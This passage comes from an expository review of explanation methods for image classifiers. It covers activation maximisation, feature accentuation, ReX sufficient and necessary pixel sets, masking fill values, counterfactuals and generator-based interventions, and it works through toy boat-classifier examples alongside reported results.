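This reply is sound within its limits, but it requires people to claim only what the images can support. A maximising image can support the hypothesis that an output responds to hulls, but the claim that the classifier called a particular photograph a boat because of its hull needs evidence about that photograph.

Another reply is to produce several different pictures for each class. This partly answers the premise that the search gives the same picture for every input, since it now gives a set. In the two-route classifier, a set containing both a hull and a sail would show both routes, so a reader would be less likely to assume that the hull produced the response at A.

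There are several ways to get such variety. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes making the image 3.5 times as large and running the search for five times as many steps. The resulting image showed several colourful objects on a grey background, which gives an idea of the range of features that activate the class output. Görgün and colleagues divided the photographs of a class into ten groups and made a picture for each group. They also made separate pictures for units that respond to unrelated things, including a ResNet50 unit that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies.

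The set is still the same for every photograph, however. A reader with pictures of a hull and a sail knows what might have produced the response at A, but not which one did. Looking at the photograph helps if only one feature is visible. At B both are, and the pictures don't show that the hull sets the probability while either feature is enough for the class. Choosing the picture from the group that most resembles the photograph would make the explanation depend on the input, but it would then describe what similar photographs have in common, including features that have no effect on the response.

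A third suggestion is to combine maximising images with other kinds of evidence. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always using them alongside real photographs that strongly activate the unit. Such photographs are useful and often easier to understand. But they are also selected without reference to the input being explained, so the premise about the missing input still applies. In the 2021 occlusion experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants who saw both photographs and synthetic images did no better than those who saw only one kind. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that example photographs can be manipulated.

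Combining a maximising image with an attribution is more promising, because an attribution uses the input and a maximising image does not. If an attribution showed that one region of photograph A was responsible for the response, and a maximising image for a unit active in that region showed a sail, together they would suggest that the classifier had responded to a sail. The causal evidence would come from the attribution, while the image would help people name what the attribution had found. If the attribution were wrong, a clear picture of a sail would make the mistake more convincing.

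Görgün and colleagues use attribution differently, within the search for a maximising input. They weight features by their relevance to an inner unit, so that a picture for a unit that detects birds' beaks needn't include the grass that often appears in photographs of birds. This deals with one source of misleading detail, but the relevance scores come from a set of reference photographs, so the picture still isn't specific to any one of them.

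### Starting the search from the actual photograph

*Feature Accentuation* answers the argument most directly, by rejecting the premise that the search never uses the input. Its method starts from the photograph that someone wants to explain and exaggerates whatever raises the activity of the chosen output or unit. It maximises

activity(x) − λ × distance(internal activity for x, internal activity for the original photograph)

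Here x is the changed photograph. The distance term keeps the network's processing of x close to its processing of the original, and λ sets how strictly it does so. At every step, the method applies the same random crops and noise to both images before comparing them.

The layer used for the comparison matters a good deal. When the penalty applied to the pixels, the search added faint patterns all over the image. When the penalty applied to a late layer, the search added objects that weren't in the photograph. An earlier layer gave the best results, with visible changes mainly in the places that already mattered.

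The two-route classifier shows why the starting point matters. A search from A strengthens only the sail, while a search from (0.72, 0.1) strengthens only the hull. The two photographs now get different explanations, and each correctly identifies the feature that produced the response. A search from B strengthens the hull, which does set the probability, but the result does not show that the sail alone would have been enough for the class.

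*Feature Accentuation* checked its images with a version of Geirhos and colleagues' test. Standard visualisations again did badly. Accentuated photographs did much better, and the internal activity they produced was, on average, more similar to that produced by photographs of the class than those photographs' activity was to one another's. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't quite show that an accentuated photograph explains the network's response to the original. The paper notes that an image can score highly without closely following the original, by using paths that the network uses for other images. An accentuated photograph may therefore show features typical of boats even if the original was an unusual boat. A larger λ reduces this risk but also allows less visible change.

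An experiment with human participants tested accentuation where it should be most useful, on photographs that activated a unit strongly but produced different internal activity in the network from the photographs that activated it most. Participants saw an explanation and then chose which of two images similar to the original would also activate the unit. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated photographs, 55.9% with the most activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. Even the highest of these is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage for accentuation, but each average has a standard error of about five points, so the experiment gives only weak support.

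Starting the search from the input being explained doesn't guarantee a correct explanation of the network's response to it. *Feature Accentuation* took a photograph of an iguana and accentuated the classes it activated least, including "school bus". The search added features of a school bus, which could lead a viewer to conclude wrongly that the network had detected something like a bus in the original photograph. Accentuation can also miss important features. If a photograph already shows a feature as strongly as possible, accentuation leaves it unchanged, so the feature that matters most may not stand out at all. The paper therefore recommends adding an attribution map that hides changes in areas that didn't affect the original response.

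There is a more general reason for this recommendation, which is that what would raise a response may differ from what produced it. Consider a classifier with

p = 0.8 × min(1, 2·x1) + 0.2·x2

The hull contributes its full 0.8 once x1 reaches 0.5, so making it clearer has no further effect. For a photograph at (0.6, 0.2), the probability is 0.84. Accentuation would strengthen the sail, because only the sail can still raise the probability. But removing the sail would lower the probability by 0.04, while removing the hull would lower it by 0.80. Someone who looked at the accentuated photograph would wrongly conclude that the classifier had responded mainly to the sail.

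Accentuation is probably most useful for diagnosing mistakes, where it can suggest something specific to test. In one example, a classifier labelled a photograph of a barber shop as a truck. The accentuated version suggested that the classifier had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. Covering the curtain in the original photograph and running the classifier again would test this.

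## Explanations computed by intervening on the input

Covering the curtain in the barber shop photograph and running the classifier again would be an intervention on the input whose classification needs explaining. Some methods make many such interventions and report the results as the explanation. They query the classifier itself, so they don't depend on a proxy working the same way as the classifier, and they start from the given input, which activation maximisation normally ignores. LIME also changes the given input, but it reports the coefficients of a fitted model instead of the changes it tried. How much these methods explain depends on which changes they try and how they make them.

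### How ReX finds a sufficient part of a photograph

ReX, which Chockler and colleagues built, treats the classifier as a causal model with two levels. The lower level has a variable for each pixel, which is 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if a fixed fill value replaces it. The upper level has one variable, which is 1 if the classifier gives the altered photograph the same class as the original. The causal model leaves out everything inside the network, so ReX needs only the classifier's outputs.

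An explanation is then a set of pixels that meets two conditions. With only these pixels visible, the classifier still returns the original class, and no smaller selection from them would be enough. Checking the second condition exactly can take a huge number of queries. Chockler and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. ReX therefore approximates:

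1. Split the photograph at random into four rectangles, and query the classifier with every combination of visible and masked rectangles.
2. Score each rectangle by its responsibility for the class.
3. Take the smallest combination that kept the class and split its rectangles again in the same way. While splitting one, keep the others in the combination visible. Stop when the pieces have fewer than ten pixels or all score the same.
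4. Repeat the whole process 20 times with new random splits, and average the scores for each pixel.
5. Start from a fully masked photograph and reveal pixels, highest score first, until the classifier returns the original class.

The last step guarantees that the revealed pixels are sufficient, but some of them may be unnecessary. The whole process takes about six seconds per photograph.

Chockler and colleagues' definition of responsibility doesn't quite match their algorithm. The definition gives a part a responsibility of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. The algorithm uses Chockler and Halpern's formula, 1/(k + 1), and counts each masked part as one change. At input B of the two-route classifier, the definition gives the hull and the sail 1 each, and the algorithm gives them 1/2 each. For p = min(x1, x2) at (0.8, 0.8), the definition gives x1 and x2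 1/2 each, and the algorithm gives them 1 each. The mismatch matters less than it otherwise would because ReX uses the scores only to guide its search and tests the final set on the classifier.

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other tools on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows how much of the photograph each tool needed, on average, to keep the class:

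| Tool | ResNet50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| Kernel SHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

The comparison favours ReX, because the other tools only rank pixels and don't look for small sufficient sets. Chockler and colleagues obtained the other tools' figures by applying ReX's last step to those tools' rankings. They also measured how fast the probability of the class rises as pixels are added in ranked order. ReX did best on this measure with ResNet50, but LIME beat it with the vision transformer on all four datasets.

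Another test used photographs with an added black patch that did not change the class. With ResNet50, 97% of the pixels in ReX's explanations lay outside the patch, compared with 85 to 92% for the other tools. Kernel SHAP scored 92% with explanations that covered two thirds of the area of these photographs, which suggests that randomly chosen pixels would score about the same. ReX was therefore the only tool that clearly avoided the patch.

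A ReX explanation is about the classifier and input being explained, and it is correct about the result of at least one intervention, masking everything else. But masking 97% of a photograph is a drastic change. Chockler and colleagues prove that their explanations fit Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause, as long as the fully masked photograph gets a different class. However, their proof is about what causes the masked photograph not to get the original class. A different set of pixels can be the cause of the original photograph's class.

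### Sufficient and necessary parts

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, add explanations that start from the unmasked photograph. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the class when all other pixels stay visible. In the two-level model, such a set is a cause of the original class under Halpern's 2015 definition. A complete explanation is a minimal set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary.

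If masking a feature means setting it to 0, the explanations for the worked examples are:

| | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A, p = max(x1, 0.9·x2) | Sail | Sail | Sail |
| Input B, p = max(x1, 0.9·x2) | Hull alone, or sail alone | Hull and sail together | Hull and sail together |
| (0.8, 0.8), p = min(x1, x2) | Hull and sail together | Hull alone, or sail alone | Hull and sail together |

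Someone who sees only the sufficient explanation "hull" at B might expect the class to change if the hull were removed, but the sail would keep it the same. The necessary explanation corrects this mistake. The complete explanation is less helpful because it is the same for the last two rows, even though their classifiers respond in opposite ways when one feature is removed.

None of these explanations shows that the hull fixes the probability at B at 0.60. Kelly and Chockler therefore also define a 1-complete explanation, which is a complete explanation that gets the same probability as the whole photograph. In one example, ResNet50 gave a photograph a probability of 0.6 for "washbasin". With the sufficient pixels alone, the probability of "washbasin" was only 0.04, still the highest of any class. The complete explanation raised it to 0.757, and bringing it back down to 0.6 required 82% of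 the photograph.

Across three networks and three datasets, ReX needed on average about 4% of the photograph for a sufficient explanation, which preserves the class, and about 53% for a 1-complete one, which also reproduces the probability. With LIME's rankings, the figures were 14% and 54%. The 1-complete set is hard to interpret because the program adds pixels until the probability matches to four decimal places, and many other sets might match it equally well.

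Masking a complete explanation also shows which class the classifier would output without those pixels. ResNet50 labelled one photograph a colobus monkey, but when the pixels around the muzzle were masked, its label changed to guenon, another kind of monkey. The muzzle therefore explains why the label was colobus rather than guenon, but not why the label was a kind of monkey.

In real image classifiers, a set of pixels that is sufficient for a class on its own may not keep that class when more of the photograph is revealed. This can't happen in the two-route classifier, where revealing more never lowers the probability. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that ResNet50 classified as a ladybug. Adding between 10 and 20 more pixels from the same photograph (they give both figures) changed the class to a young newt, although the whole photograph was classified as a ladybug. They define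 a stricter kind of explanation, whose pixels must keep the class under a whole range of maskings. In practice, their program tests only two pictures at each step, one with just the chosen pixels visible and one with just those pixels masked.

### Several valid explanations

The two sufficient explanations at B are equally valid, so a tool that returns only one of them is leaving out the other. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) extends ReX to search for several sufficient explanations. In one example, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "tennis racket". Two of the sufficient sets included part of the racket and had a probability of about 0.23. A third showed part of the player's shorts and had a probability of 0.25. A user who saw only the piece of racket would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

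The shorts are worth investigating, but their sufficiency on a masked background doesn't establish that they affected the original response. Masking them while leaving the racket visible would test whether the probability depended on them.

Listing every explanation is not practical, because the number can grow exponentially. If a classifier needed any 10 of 20 patches, it would have 184,756 minimal sufficient sets. A tool has to select a few, and its selection rule affects what the reader learns.

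### What to put in place of the hidden pixels

All of these results depend on the fill value. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, masked a photograph of an ibex with several fill values and looked for the pixels that were enough for EfficientNet-V2 to return "ibex". For each fill value they found a set of pixels that was enough but contained no part of the animal. The masked pictures were off-distribution inputs, and the fill itself may have contributed to the answer. Each explanation was correct for the masked picture but gave little information about the ibex.

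Their solution is to leave the photograph intact and switch off parts of the network. For convolutional networks, which compute each internal value from a small window of the layer before, the procedure is:

1. Choose which pixels to hide, and pass the whole photograph through the first layer.
2. For each internal value, work out what fraction of its window came from visible parts of the photograph.
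3. Set the value to zero if that fraction is not above a chosen threshold.
4. Pass the remaining values to the next layer and repeat.

If no pixels are hidden, the altered network gives exactly the same output as the original for every input.

Chanchal and colleagues tested this on three networks and three datasets, with 150 photographs from each. They pasted each explanation onto 100 plain backgrounds and 100 photographs of other classes, and counted how often the network still returned the original class. They report that their explanations did 30 to 40% better on average than those from other methods. The explanations also transferred up to 22% better from one network to another.

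They also compared the explanations using the Dice score, which is 1 for identical sets of pixels and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Explanations made with different fill values scored between 0.56 and 0.78 against one another, but only 0.2 to 0.47 against explanations made by switching off parts of the network. So the way a tool hides pixels can change most of the explanation, even for the same photograph and network.

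The improvement is real but harder to interpret than it looks. An explanation pasted onto a plain background is itself an off-distribution input, so this part of the test measures how well explanations preserve the class in unusual images. When pasted onto photographs of other classes, even the explanations that had kept more than 90% of the original probability preserved the class only about 20% of the time. Setting internal values to zero may also put the network into a state that no photograph would produce, in which case the off-distribution problem would move from the input to the network's internal values.

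Chanchal and colleagues acknowledge that some information from hidden pixels also gets through, because a window at the edge of a hidden region contains both visible and hidden pixels, and the method has to keep or discard the whole value. Their method so far works only for convolutional networks. It also requires access to the network's internals, so someone who can only query a classifier still has to choose a fill value.

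### The smallest change that alters the class

A counterfactual explanation shows how the input would have to differ for the classifier to return another class. For someone whose loan application was rejected, it might be a slightly higher income. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who made the idea popular in a law journal article, proposed searching for the changed input x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′) + λ × (f(x′) − target)²

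Here x is the original input, f is the classifier's output and the target is the output the person wants. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to the target, and the distance term keeps the change to x small.

At input A, the smallest change that takes the input out of the class lowers only the sail feature. At B, it lowers both features slightly, which shows a joint effect that removing one feature at a time would miss. Each result is true of this classifier and this input, and anyone can check it with one query. But each result describes only one changed input, the same weakness that White and d'Avila Garcez found in telling Mr Jones a single income figure. CLEAR avoids this by also reporting an equation.

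The nearest change may not be unique. For p = min(x1, x2) at (0.8, 0.8), lowering either feature to just under 0.5 loses the class, and the two changes are equally small. Even without a tie, which change is nearest depends on how distance is measured. The two-route classifier does not assign the class to a photograph at (0.4, 0.4), but it would if the hull were raised by 0.10 or the sail by 0.156. The hull's change is smaller in raw terms. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much the feature usually varies. If sails vary twice as much as hulls, the sail's change counts as only 0.078 and becomes the nearer one.

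The nearest change may also be impossible. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, imagine telling a loan applicant that the bank would have approved his loan if he had made a negative number of late payments. In photographs, the nearest change is often speckle too faint to see, for the same reason that an unrestricted search for a maximising input returns noise. Such a change alters the response, but it does not help someone find out whether the sail mattered.

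### Changing what a generator draws

One way to avoid impossible inputs is to change a photograph through a generator that has learned what real photographs look like. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues train a generator whose input is a short list of numbers, called factors. They divide the factors into two groups, α and β. Changing α should change the classifier's output, while changing β should alter only things the classifier ignores. Training maximises

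C(α, Y) + λ × D

where Y is the classifier's output, C measures the causal influence of α on Y, and D measures how closely the generated images match the real data. If λ is too small, the generator may draw things that never occur. If it is too large, α may have little to do with the classifier.

The measure of causal influence is information flow. Suppose someone sets α to a random value and asks how much that value reveals about the classifier's output. If the output probabilities are always the same whatever the value of α, the answer is zero. In symbols, for discrete values,

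information flow = sum over α of p(α) × sum over y of p(y | do(α)) × log [ p(y | do(α)) / q(y) ]

where q(y) is the average of p(y | do(α)) over all values of α. Mutual information, a standard measure of association, has the same formula with p(y | α) in place of p(y | do(α)).

Mutual information and information flow can differ greatly, as SHAP's observational and interventional averages do. For example, if hull and sail always match, a sail that the classifier ignores has high mutual information with the output but no information flow to it.

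O'Shaughnessy and colleagues avoid this difference by drawing all the factors, both α and β, independently. Nothing else in their causal model influences α, so observing a value of α has the same implications for the output as setting it. Therefore p(y | α) equals p(y | do(α)), and information flow equals mutual information, which is easier to estimate. They stress that mutual information generally measures correlation, and that interpreting it causally depends on their modelling choices.

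One test of the method used a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, with one α factor and seven β factors. Changing the α factor opened or closed the loops that separate a 3 from an 8, which changed the classifier's output. Changing a β factor altered the slant or thickness of the strokes but not the output. LIME and similar tools can't show this difference clearly, because all three features involve the same pixels. On a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, replacing an α factor with a random value reduced accuracy considerably, while replacing a β factor had almost no effect.

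A method that keeps its images realistic by staying within the training data cannot test combinations of features that the data lacks. If hull and sail always match in the training photographs, the generator may learn a single factor that makes both clearer. Changing that factor would affect the two-route classifier's output, but would not show whether the hull or the sail was responsible. Masking the sail alone would separate their effects, but would produce a photograph unlike any in the data.

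The generator is also an auxiliary model, but it doesn't imitate the classifier, so the argument from equal outputs doesn't apply to it directly. However, the classifier responds to an image that the generator has redrawn, which may differ from the original in unintended ways. As with maximising inputs, a viewer may attribute something to the classifier that comes from the generator. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations rely on neural networks that are themselves hard to understand. The method also needs the classifier's gradients during training, so ordinary query access is not enough.

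### Changing one property by degrees

Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, let the user name the property to change. An image-editing model receives a photograph and an instruction such as making a dog's fur darker. By increasing the strength of the instruction in steps, they get a series of pictures that runs from light fur to dark, and they run the classifier on each. Their score is the average size of the slope:

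score = (1/n) × sum over the n steps of |change in output per step|

They use the size of each change because rises and falls could otherwise cancel out. In their example, someone edits a young person's hair from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might guess an older age for grey hair and a younger one again for white, since some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only the first and last pictures would suggest that hair colour had no effect. To check that a score isn't noise, they shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled series scores as high.

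The method was tested on three classifiers of cats and dogs, one trained on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur of a light-coloured dog changed the answer of both biased classifiers but not that of the ordinary one. The scores hardly differed, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. Averaged over all the photographs of dark cats, the difference was much clearer, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 against 0.0015. For a single photograph, the plotted outputs may therefore be more informative than the score. The significance test doesn't help much either, since every result for that dog was significant, including a score of 0.00006 for darkening the background.

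Penzel and Denzler also compared their score with other explanation methods at predicting whether an edit would change the class. For the two biased classifiers, their score was right 84% and 82% of the time, while LIME was right 59% and 57% of the time and no other method exceeded 68%. The comparison favours their score because it is calculated from the classifier's outputs on the edited pictures, which already show whether the class changed, while the other methods' predictions were based on how much their maps changed.

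At input B, changing one property at a time has the same limitation as removing one feature at a time, because fading out either the hull or the sail leaves the class unchanged. The result also depends on the direction of the change, since strengthening the sail has no effect until it passes 0.667 and then raises the probability to 0.90. A score therefore applies only to the range of changes in the series. It also assumes that the steps are evenly spaced, which is hard to check for a property like fur colour.

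An editing model may change more than instructed, but the user can inspect the edited images. Some interventions don't need an editing model. To study skin lesion classifiers, Penzel and Denzler blended coloured patches into photographs of melanomas, because such patches appear with harmless moles in a known dataset. A ResNet18 trained on biased data then tended to classify the melanomas as harmless. Penzel and Denzler also photographed toy animals on a turntable to test how orientation affected the image model CLIP. CLIP matched each animal to its correct description best when the toy stood sideways to the camera.

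However, the user has to think of the property first. Penzel and Denzler suggest combining their method with others that search for properties a classifier might use. A user could find a candidate property with a proxy or a maximising input, then edit the photograph to see whether that property affected this response.
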